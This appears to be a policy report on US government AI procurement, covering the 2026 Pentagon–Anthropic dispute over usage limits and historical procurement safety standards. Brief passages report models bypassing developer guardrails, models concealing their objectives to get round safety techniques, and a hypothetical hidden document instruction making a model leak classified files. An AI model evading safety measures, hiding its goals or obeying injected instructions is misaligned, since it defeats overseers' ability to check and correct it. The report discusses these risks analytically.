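The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its own purchases after the company insisted on two usage limits, and it required "any lawful use" terms from whoever replaced Anthropic. The department's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

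There is less evidence that rivals loosened their limits to win. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns, though he was negotiating at the time and had reason to make Anthropic look isolated. If his claim was true, the other vendors may have had few limits to give up, and the Pentagon changed who got the work more than it changed anyone's terms. OpenAI added wording on surveillance after winning the deal, so its published terms became somewhat stricter.

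#### What happened to technical safeguards?

"Any lawful use" did not require OpenAI to remove its technical safeguards, which may still block some uses that the contract allows.

Anthropic had less control over Claude in practice, despite its stricter terms. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The national security version, Claude Gov, only records risk scores. Anthropic could not see those scores or what the Pentagon asked Claude. The two limits were clear, but Anthropic had almost no way to check whether agencies followed them. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower.

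A limit that Anthropic could not enforce was less of a threat to operations than the Pentagon claimed, and less of a protection against misuse than Anthropic's supporters might assume. It would have worked mainly through officials who obeyed the contract because they had signed it.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also discourage technical safeguards. The majority treated restrictions trained into a model as a way of manipulating it. By that reasoning, the government could call a model a risk because its developer had trained it to refuse to help with biological weapons, one of the restrictions Katsas described. Hegseth would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but he had made the same findings about Anthropic, and the court accepted them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association,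 a trade group, warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

GSA's first draft clause for civilian agencies briefly went further than the Pentagon's demand by banning such refusals outright.

#### What refusing cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

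Most of the predicted loss depended on the wider bans, which Lin blocked after a month. The government cited Anthropic's higher valuation and press reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her order had already stopped the measures by then. Some civilian agencies also wanted Anthropic's products enough to keep buying them, as the Department of Health and Human Services did in October. According to news reports in April, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos, the company's new model.

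Anthropic therefore lost most of its classified military work, but its overall business seems to have kept growing. The refusal may have attracted some customers who admired it, but demand for a better model would also explain the growth. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic still estimated its lost business in the billions.

Other vendors will probably pay more attention to the threat than to how Anthropic fared. Suppose a company thinks keeping a usage limit is worth $300 million because it reassures other customers and helps recruit engineers. If the worst outcome is losing a $200 million contract, the company should keep the limit. But a one-in-ten chance of also losing $2 billion elsewhere raises the expected cost to $400 million, and the company should then drop the limit. Henderson similarly wrote that Anthropic's replacement must agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated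 a national security threat".

The Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If courts hold the government to limits like this, a vendor has less to fear from refusing a term, because it risks losing its military business but not its other customers.

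#### Other kinds of safety

The dispute provides little evidence about how the Pentagon values reliability, security or behaviour within intended bounds. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting and did not call it unsafe or insecure. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The Pentagon did not drop Claude for failing a test, and if two vendors both accepted its terms, it could still prefer the more reliable model.

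The limit on autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, since Anthropic defended it by saying the model was not good enough yet. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" has less reason to volunteer such a warning. Without one, the Pentagon would have to find the weakness through its own tests.

### Testing and loyalty in the June memorandum

On 6 June, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that addresses testing and vendors' conduct. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as part of a more cautious approach, prompted partly by the dispute with Anthropic and partly by advanced models that had bypassed their developers' guardrails.

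The memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" for AI across the national security agencies, including testing, evaluation and verification, with aims that include reliability and integrity. This could reward vendors whose systems are reliable and secure, if officials use the results to choose between them. Testing also matters more once vendors stop restricting risky uses, because it is then the main way to discover that a model isn't ready for such a use.

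It also bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans. This only partly addresses Anthropic's concern, which was about surveillance that existing law might permit.

Agencies may also terminate contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with" administration policy. Such conduct could include shipping models with hidden flaws, but Klare expects the government to use the power against companies that impose unauthorised usage limits. Vendors can reduce the risk of losing a contract over flaws by testing more, but the surest way to reduce the risk of losing one over usage limits is to drop the limits.

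Constantin reports that the other provision requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that military personnel depend on. This addresses the Pentagon's fear that a model will stop working during an operation. It also limits moral hazard, because a vendor cannot quietly substitute a cheaper model. But it can delay security fixes. If a vendor discovers that a hidden instruction in a document can make its model leak classified files, the fix is a modification, so the model stays vulnerable until an official approves it.

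## Have purchasing rules made whole industries safer before?

A purchasing rule improves safety most when it changes the product a company sells to everyone. Hickok and Hu expected federal AI rules to spread this way, and governments have tried the same approach with cars, computers, buildings and software. In most of these cases, "safety" means crash protection or computer security. Two of the best-documented cases are about energy use, but they help explain how a public buyer's standard reaches private customers.

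### Airbags in government cars

In the early 1980s, almost no new American cars had airbags. The General Services Administration (GSA) asked for 5,000 cars with airbags, and only Ford offered to supply them. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 5,300 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year (including 300 for the Defense Department) and 1,500 from the 1987 model year. The 1,500 cars cost $12 million, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

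The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, helped to buy the first cars and paid for airbags in 539 police cars, hoping that others would follow. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that NHTSA could legally encourage other fleet owners to order cars with airbags.

The government's Tempos made up only about one in 2,000 of the roughly 11 million new cars Americans bought in 1985, but they were useful as a trial. By March 1989 the airbags had inflated in 167 crashes, and none of the drivers was known to have a severe or critical injury. One driver died in a collision with a truck that destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could inflate. Two airbags had gone off in parked, empty cars, which led to design changes. The airbags usually worked when needed and seldom went off otherwise, but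 Roberts had no similar cars without airbags to compare them with, so the record doesn't show how many injuries they prevented.

Ford also offered the system to commercial fleets, as described in *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, and some insurance companies bought it. Airbags later became standard, more likely because of regulation than because of the government's purchase. In July 1984, before the government's Tempos were on the road, the transportation secretary ordered carmakers to fit driver's airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) reports the government's estimate that airbags had saved 15,000 lives since that order. The purchase may have helped persuade carmakers to choose airbags over automatic belts, but nobody can say how much it added because it came so close to the regulation.

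### A sleep mode for office computers

In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced Energy Star, a voluntary label for efficient computers and monitors. To earn it, a machine had to switch to a sleep mode that used no more than 30 watts, about 70% less than normal. According to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), manufacturers had largely solved the technical problems but saw no demand. One company's marketing department had told its product staff not to bother.

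In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the energy-efficiency standard. His reason was that the government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment (*Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, Federal Register, 1993). The order applied to purchases from that October (*Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*).

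Manufacturers responded quickly. Within about a year, nearly 300 companies were participating and more than 75 of them already had products on sale, according to E Magazine's *The Coming of Green Computers*. By the end of 1994, buyers could choose from over 2,000 models of computers, monitors and printers.

The standard was cheap to meet, partly because laptop makers were already developing ways to save battery power. It also saved private customers money. A computer that uses 100 watts when awake and 30 when asleep saves 350 kilowatt-hours a year if it sleeps for 5,000 hours, which is worth $28 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to keep making a less efficient version for private customers.

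The timing suggests that the order increased the number of efficient models, though the label was already a year old and some growth would have happened without the order. The effect on electricity use is less certain. EPA estimates that Energy Star office equipment had saved more than 500 billion kilowatt-hours by 2012, but it was evaluating its own programme, and the figure includes the effects of much stricter later standards. Early machines could also earn the label but still waste power because nobody had turned on the sleep mode. EPA eventually required manufacturers to turn it on before shipping.

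### Green buildings in California

The most careful measurement of a purchasing rule's effect on private customers comes from construction. Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a certificate that a nonprofit awards to buildings with enough environmental features, such as bicycle racks and cleaned-up land. In the 2000s some Californian cities began to require it for their own new buildings, but not for private ones.

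*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared 26 of these cities with 180 that had no such rule, using data from 2001 to 2008. It matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough guide to how much residents cared about the environment.

For each year a city had its rule, private developers registered 2.1 more projects for LEED than developers in the matched cities. That is nearly 30% of the average total of 7.4 projects over the whole period. Bordering cities without a rule of their own also gained about 0.15 projects a year, or 12% of their average total. Officials in a city with a green-building rule might also have approved green private projects faster, but they had no power to do that in bordering cities, so faster approvals would not explain the gain there.

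Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers hesitated to plan a LEED building until local architects and contractors knew the standard, and those professionals hesitated to learn it until developers asked for it. The rules made the city a guaranteed customer for those professionals. Cities with a rule gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than the matched cities. The effect wasn't clearly larger in greener cities, so the rules probably didn't work just by telling people that LEED existed.

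The evidence is weaker when the researchers follow the same cities before and after the rule. Private registrations still grew faster in the cities that adopted a rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant in the larger group of bordering cities, but professionals there had started getting accredited faster before the rules took effect, perhaps because they had followed the public debate or for an unrelated reason.

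Registration also shows only that a developer intends to seek a certificate. The study did not measure whether the buildings used less energy, and LEED gives more weight to a building's design than to how much electricity it actually uses.

Conditions were unusually favourable because government accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, and certified buildings earned rents 3 to 5% higher than similar uncertified ones. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government's share of spending is small, private buyers gain little from the standard, or the standard is already mature.

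### The Orange Book

In 1983 the Pentagon published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. A system with the modest C2 rating had to let users control who could read their files and keep a record of what users did. Systems rated B or A also had to enforce restrictions that users could not override. For example, they had to stop an untrusted program from copying secret material into a file that people without clearance could read.

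Officials expected vendors to begin at C2 and work their way up. Lipner (2015) explains why few did in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He helped review the criteria and later worked for Microsoft, so his account may be more sympathetic to vendors than an evaluator's would be.

A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2. By 1990 the government had turned its attention to this lower rating, with the slogan "C2 by '92", but vendors had completed only 12 evaluations at C2 and even fewer at the higher ratings. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it.

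This produced more certified products. The number of evaluations at all ratings rose from about three a year before 1991 to 17 in 1994, though some were repeat evaluations of new versions. But the certificates often came late. Windows NT 4.0 received its rating on 2 December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). The product was then more than three years old, and Microsoft released its successor, Windows 2000, eleven weeks later.

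Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security program for mainframes, as an example of a likely C2 product. But RACF got a lower rating in 1984, apparently because new files could contain data from deleted ones. The final text had no such examples, so evaluators worked out the requirements for themselves. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

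The standard was also designed for an older kind of computer. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) quotes a consultant who called the standard "a product of the mainframe era", when many people shared one machine in a locked room. An intruder could bypass the protections on an office computer by starting it from a floppy disk. By the late 1990s, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products were no harder to attack than others.

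The Orange Book may still have done some good for ordinary computers. Most major vendors added the C2 controls to their standard operating systems, where they are common today. Lipner doubts that anyone can say whether vendors would have added them anyway. He concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and that neither businesses nor agencies valued much of what it asked for.

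### Cloud services, contractors and software

More recent security rules have a better reputation. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, presents them as a blueprint for AI. It says the US government's cybersecurity framework has become the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. But its evidence is a summary of comments that organisations sent to the government, and companies could have adopted the framework because it was useful and free rather than because of purchasing rules.

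#### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, covers cloud services, meaning software and storage that a vendor runs on its own computers. An independent assessor checks each service against a long list of security controls, and the vendor must keep reporting on its security after approval. Once one agency has approved a service, other agencies can reuse the assessment results.

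FedRAMP's effect on other customers is mixed. Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centres for American government work, so some of the extra protection stays there. FedRAMP has also approved some of both companies' ordinary commercial services, which gives private customers the same controls. It is hard to know how much FedRAMP contributed to this, because banks and hospitals also demand secure cloud services.

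#### CMMC

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check whether contractors protect the sensitive military information they hold. Contractors had mostly vouched for their own security. From 10 November 2026, many of them would have needed an outside assessor's approval.

The Pentagon suspended the Phase 2 requirements of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme, in July 2026 (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). Contractors must still follow the security rules and assess themselves (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) says government research had suggested that outside assessment would drive many companies out of defence work. It also cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses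 more than $7 billion. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) still described the programme as under review at the end of August.

The Pentagon also had too few assessors. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said it needed thousands but had only about 100. If each assessor checked 50 contractors a year, 100 assessors would need ten years to check 50,000.

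Self-assessment is a poor substitute for independent assessment. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two industry surveys in which contractors had become more confident of their compliance than they could demonstrate. The companies behind the surveys sell compliance services and benefit from such findings, but overconfidence is unsurprising when contractors assess themselves.

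CMMC was also unlikely to benefit other customers much, because it protects military information that contractors hold, and a contractor can keep that information on a separate part of its network.

#### Software attestation

In 2020 hackers broke into federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds' network software. The Biden administration responded by requiring software vendors to state that they followed certain secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the policy to September 2022 and the approval of a common form for these statements to March 2024.

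The requirement ended in January 2026. OMB director Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and told agencies to set their own requirements according to risk, though they could keep using the form. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the main federal purchasing rules.

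Lipner, who now leads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argues that a company with a mature security programme could sign easily, and that one form for the whole government gave vendors a clear message. If each agency writes its own form, vendors will spend time on paperwork instead of security. SAFECode's members are probably better prepared than a small vendor that has never documented how it writes software.

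Vought had a point when he called the policy unproven. A signature does not show that a vendor followed the practices, and the common form was required for less than two years, which left little time to learn whether signers' software had fewer flaws.

### Why some standards spread

| Rule | How a buyer could check | What other customers gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | Crash records | Protection in a crash | Two main orders, alongside a new regulation |
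| Energy Star | A power meter | Lower electricity bills | About two decades by 2012, with stricter limits |
| Green building | An outside certificate | Higher rents | Throughout the study |
| Orange Book | A slow government evaluation | Basic access controls, but little from the higher ratings | About 16 years |
| FedRAMP | An independent assessment | Better security where they shared a service | Since 2011 |
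| CMMC | Mostly self-assessment | Little | Outside assessment suspended before it became compulsory |
| Software attestation | The vendor's signature | More secure software, if vendors changed their practices | Less than two years for the common form |

The government's share of the market explains less than one might expect about how far a safety standard spreads. Airbags spread even though the government's order covered a tiny share of new cars, while the Orange Book's standards spread less despite the backing of the whole national security establishment. The standards that spread furthest gave private customers something they wanted. A large government share matters most when a safeguard doesn't benefit other customers, because government sales must then cover its cost. This is discouraging for AI because governments account for a small share of the largest developers' sales.

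Private customers want some of the same properties in AI as government agencies do. A bank that uses a chatbot wants it to give correct answers, keep customers' files private, and not move money without permission. A vendor that improved these properties to meet a benefits agency's purchasing rule could advertise the improvements to the bank. The bank gains much less from a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, and the model is less useful to it when it wrongly refuses a harmless request. Resistance to misuse is therefore the property least likely to spread through private demand.

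Customer demand alone may not be enough to make AI companies improve reliability and security. In the Californian study, developers had reasons to build green but waited for someone else to move first. AI testing may be stuck in the same way. Few vendors publish results on a common test, so buyers can't compare them, and independent testers have little reason to develop tests that nobody asks for. If large agencies required results from an outside tester, they could create a testing industry that private buyers would also use.

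#### A separate version for the government

A vendor can avoid changing its main product by selling the government a different one. In 1995 Microsoft told customers who needed the C2-rated version of Windows NT 3.5 to order it directly from its sales office. AI vendors can also sell the government a separate version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov.

Whether a vendor adds a safeguard for all customers or only for government agencies depends on the cost of the safeguard. Suppose agencies account for 5% of a model's use, so a filter against misuse that costs $40 million a year to run for all customers would cost $2 million for agencies alone. If maintaining a separate version costs another $10 million a year, the government-only filter costs $12 million in total. The vendor will limit the filter to agencies unless it is worth at least $28 million a year to its other customers.

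Now suppose engineers cut the filter's running cost to one fortieth, roughly what Anthropic's researchers achieved with theirs. Running it for everyone would then cost $1 million, and a separate version would waste money. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can therefore help a purchasing rule spread, even if the government buys no more AI than before.

Separate versions also keep bad requirements from reaching other customers. Claude Gov's weaker safeguards, for example, do not affect the model the public uses. If vendors sold only one version and the government demanded looser limits, everyone would get them.

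#### Standards that keep up

Energy Star worked partly because a manufacturer could test a product against the 30-watt limit in an afternoon. An agency can count a chatbot's wrong answers almost as easily, but it has no comparable measure of whether the chatbot stays within its set limits. If the standard is vague, vendors could end up writing documents for evaluators without changing the product, as happened with the Orange Book.

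A precise standard gives suppliers little reason to exceed it, and Simcoe and Toffel note that it could even lead some to do less than they would without it. The EPA dealt with this by lowering its power limit for computers in sleep mode over the years, from 30 watts to 2 or less.

AI also changes faster than operating systems did in the 1990s. A three-year evaluation would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within a year. Automated tests, rerun after each model update, would be more practical, provided someone revises them as the risks change.

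#### A buyer that doesn't change its mind

Suppose a vendor must spend $200,000 to prepare for a new requirement and will gain $300,000 in profit if the requirement takes effect. Preparing is worthwhile only if the vendor thinks the chance of it taking effect is better than two in three. The Pentagon suspended its CMMC requirement after some contractors had paid early for an assessment, and those contractors may wait longer next time.

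AI vendors also have reason to doubt that purchasing rules will last. OMB's 2024 guidance on AI, which CSET hoped purchasing rules would enforce, lasted about a year before the April 2025 memoranda replaced it. GSA's clause changed twice in 2026 before it took effect, and GSA can withdraw it without a new law. A vendor might still write a document to satisfy such a rule, but it is less likely to redesign its testing.

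#### Who would do the checking?

Independent checking matters most where buyers can't verify a supplier's claims themselves. Anyone with a power meter could catch a false Energy Star claim, but a customer can't tell from finished software whether its programmers followed secure practices. Most safety properties of AI are closer to the software case.

Assessors would be scarce for AI too, but the number of companies to check depends on what the government wants to know. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a national institute could test each model for resistance to misuse and let every agency use the results, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. Thousands of vendors may sell products built on those models, and checking them all would create a queue like the one CMMC faced. CSET recommends reserving compliance audits for systems that pose greater risks, with outside auditors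 doing the work and the government making the final decision. A benefits chatbot that can stop someone's payments would then be audited, but one that only gives office opening hours would not.

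## Can purchasing rules stand in for safety legislation?

Unlike a safety law, a purchasing rule affects only companies that want to sell to the government. Its force therefore depends on what those companies would lose by refusing, and the largest AI developers would lose little directly.

### How much of the market is the government?

Estimates of US government spending on AI depend heavily on which contracts are counted. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, or a little under $3 billion a year. The government committed about $793 billion to all contracts in the 2025 fiscal year (GAO, *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025*, 2026), so AI made up less than 0.5% of the total.

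Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts total spending at $5.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year. That is more than four times the annual rate that Denford and colleagues found for an overlapping period, January 2022 to September 2023. A search for the words "artificial intelligence" misses a claims-processing contract that includes AI without naming it and picks up a consultant's contract that mentions AI in passing.

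Both estimates are small beside the developers' sales. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $68 billion a year, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI was selling at a pace of about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If every dollar of federal AI contracts had gone to these two companies, it would have made up about 2.5% of their sales. Their actual share is lower, because much of the money goes to contractors such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, which may pass only part of it to a model's developer. (The comparison leaves out state, local and foreign governments.)

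Anthropic's own forecast supports this. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters summary of court filings from March 2026, reports that the company expected more than $500 million of recurring public-sector revenue that year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than three days.

The government's share could grow. Anthropic told the court that the pace of its public-sector sales had quadrupled between December and January, and that it expected multiple billions of dollars from those sales within five years. The contracts that Denford and colleagues found allow orders of up to $91.8 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be about 8% of the two developers' current sales, but agencies often order much less than the maximum.

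The Defense Department accounts for almost 99% of that $91.8 billion. Deltek found a smaller defence share, 72% of the money committed in the earlier years. On either figure, a civilian agency buying a benefits chatbot has little influence by itself. The Defense Department has the most influence, and it spent early 2026 demanding fewer limits on how it could use AI.

### What a company can lose elsewhere

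Revenue share understates the government's power, because other customers react when it excludes a supplier. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company's chief commercial officer said negotiations with financial institutions, together worth about $180 million, had been disrupted. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. A partner switched to a rival's model, which ended more than $100 million of expected sales. These examples add up to about $300 million, twice the $150 million in annual defence revenue that Anthropic expected to lose immediately.

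Anthropic made these estimates in a lawsuit where it needed to show serious harm. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told a hearing at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, whereas the filings described more than 100 inquiries from worried customers. After a court blocked the widest measures, the company's revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third.

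Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence of actual damage, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

An exclusion also affects companies that build on the excluded model. The design software company Figma used Claude for AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports Figma's warning that a ban could hurt its government sales if it could not find a suitable replacement. Such a company has a reason to choose a model the government accepts, even if it sells very little to the government.

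Classified work may also be worth more than the contracts pay. Anthropic advertises that it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and a bank might take that as evidence of good security. But the company says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is roughly what it expected to earn from the public sector in 2026, so it might not accept a rule it strongly opposed just to keep government sales.

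These wider losses come from public exclusion, and an ordinary safety requirement does not carry that threat. If a benefits agency asks for test results and a vendor chooses not to bid, the vendor loses one order and no bank hears about it. An agency could threaten more, but a threat large enough to influence a company with $17 billion in quarterly sales is a crude way to get a better test report.

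### The case for regulating through contracts

Purchasing rules are quick to make. GSA took about seven months to turn the first draft of its AI clause into a mandatory rule, without asking Congress for a new law. That speed matters when developers replace their models within a year. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, saw purchasing rules as a way to make the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk binding on companies, as had happened in cybersecurity.

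A broader argument comes from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, who want governments to use purchasing, insurance, auditing and investors' checks alongside regulation. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks already puts off business customers, so a developer that reduces the uncertainty should win more sales. They express the value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

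RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation.

Suppose a county is choosing between two chatbots. The first should save $2.0 million a year, but its vendor publishes no test results, so the uncertainty in that estimate, σ, is $1.5 million. The second should save $1.8 million, and good test results reduce σ to $0.5 million. If the county subtracts λσ from the expected savings and λ is 0.5, the first chatbot is worth $1.25 million a year and the second $1.55 million. The county should choose the second even if it costs up to $300,000 more a year. If federal contracts required every vendor to publish comparable results, private customers could make the same calculation.

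This approach stops working where the formula omits a harm. Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately includes it, so the county still has little reason to pay for resistance to misuse. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

Requiring vendors to carry insurance would leave a similar gap. An insurer can charge a careless vendor more, but only for losses it could cover. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance requirements would therefore put the least pressure on vendors to prevent the worst harms.

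Supporters of purchasing rules also expect other buyers to copy good ones, and Axios observes that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become "de facto rules" beyond the military. But buyers can just as easily copy a rule that weakens protection against misuse. In 2026, two months after the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" term, GSA put a version of it into its first draft for civilian agencies.

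### The case against "regulation by contract"

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that at least one other company, probably xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

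Altman's remark describes a problem that a law could solve but a contract cannot. Suppose two companies both want to keep a limit on surveillance, but each would rather drop it than lose a $200 million contract. If the buyer objects to the limit, each has a reason to drop it before the other does. If a law imposed the limit on both, neither could win the contract by dropping it.

The public also knows little about many of these agreements. OpenAI called its Pentagon deal an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal form, and published only part of the text. The legal form determines what happens in a dispute. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to how the government is using its product usually has to keep performing and seek compensation later. Under an Other Transaction agreement, it has only the dispute process it negotiated.

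A vendor may not have a direct contract with the agency using its model. Some military users, for instance, accessed Claude through Palantir's software. Limits on the model's use may then depend on a commercial agreement between the vendor and the intermediary, which the agency did not sign.

Public pressure changed OpenAI's terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Altman then used a social media post to announce new wording on surveillance. Tillipman objects to settling rules for military surveillance this way, without formal review. Public pressure also depends on people hearing and caring about a deal, which is unlikely for a benefits chatbot.

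Her most serious objection is that the government interprets the limits on its own conduct. OpenAI's published terms refer to existing laws and policies, so the Pentagon is the first to decide what the terms allow. If its lawyers adopt a looser reading next year, the contract will permit more without any change in its wording. OpenAI says the agreement applies those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but outsiders cannot judge how well this works without the full text.

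Technical safeguards could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a lawsuit months later cannot. However, in its January strategy, the Pentagon told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract terms. She also points out that OpenAI's published terms leave open whether its safeguards or a lawful use would prevail if the two conflicted.

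These objections apply most strongly to privately negotiated deals about what the government itself may do. GSA's clause is public, applies the same wording to many vendors, and changed after public comment. When it requires a vendor to report weaker guardrails, the government is regulating the vendor's conduct rather than its own. A new administration could still drop the clause, as happened with the 2024 AI guidance.

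### Systems the government never buys

Even a strict and permanent purchasing rule would fail to cover many AI systems. A companion chatbot for teenagers, a fraud tool built on a freely downloadable model, and a trading system inside a bank may never appear in a government tender.

Other risks arise during development, before there is a product to sell. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warns that a model misbehaving in this work could introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their behaviour may decline.

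This concerns behaviour within intended bounds, but a purchasing official would see it late, if at all. An agency might spend a month testing a chatbot whose underlying model had acquired a hidden flaw a year earlier. GSA's clause does not help, because it exempts AI that contractors use only internally.

### How far can a president go?

A president could try to close part of this gap by requiring contractors to meet safety standards throughout their business. The usual legal basis for such requirements is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system of government purchasing. The courts have not settled how much the Act allows.

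In 1978 President Carter ordered agencies to deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his voluntary limits on wages and prices, which he had set to slow inflation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), reasoning that lower inflation would probably reduce the government's costs. But it required a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between the policy and economical, efficient purchasing, and warned that it was not writing the president a "blank check".

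In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) because federal labour law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the president could not use contracts to take away a freedom that Congress had left to them.

More recent rulings have been stricter about the connection to purchasing. In 2021, President Biden ordered contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, arguing that fewer absences would make their work more efficient. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), an appeals court in Atlanta concluded that the 1949 law probably did not authorise such a broad health requirement. The appeals court for the western states disagreed, but set its ruling aside after Biden ended the mandate in 2023. The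 Supreme Court never decided the question.

A purchasing rule has a weaker legal basis the more it resembles general safety regulation. Under any of these rulings, the president could probably require vendors to test the chatbots that agencies buy, because wrong answers and leaks cost the government money. He might also be able to require better security at a developer's own offices, since an intruder who tampered with a model there could harm the agencies that use it. A rule about how the developer designs a companion app for teenagers would be much harder to defend, because it has almost nothing to do with what the government buys.

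If Congress passed an AI law, it could limit purchasing policy as well as support it. Suppose the law allowed developers to release a certain kind of model after a basic test. If a president then refused to buy anything from companies that had released such a model, that policy might face the objection that defeated Clinton's order.

### The alternatives in December 2026

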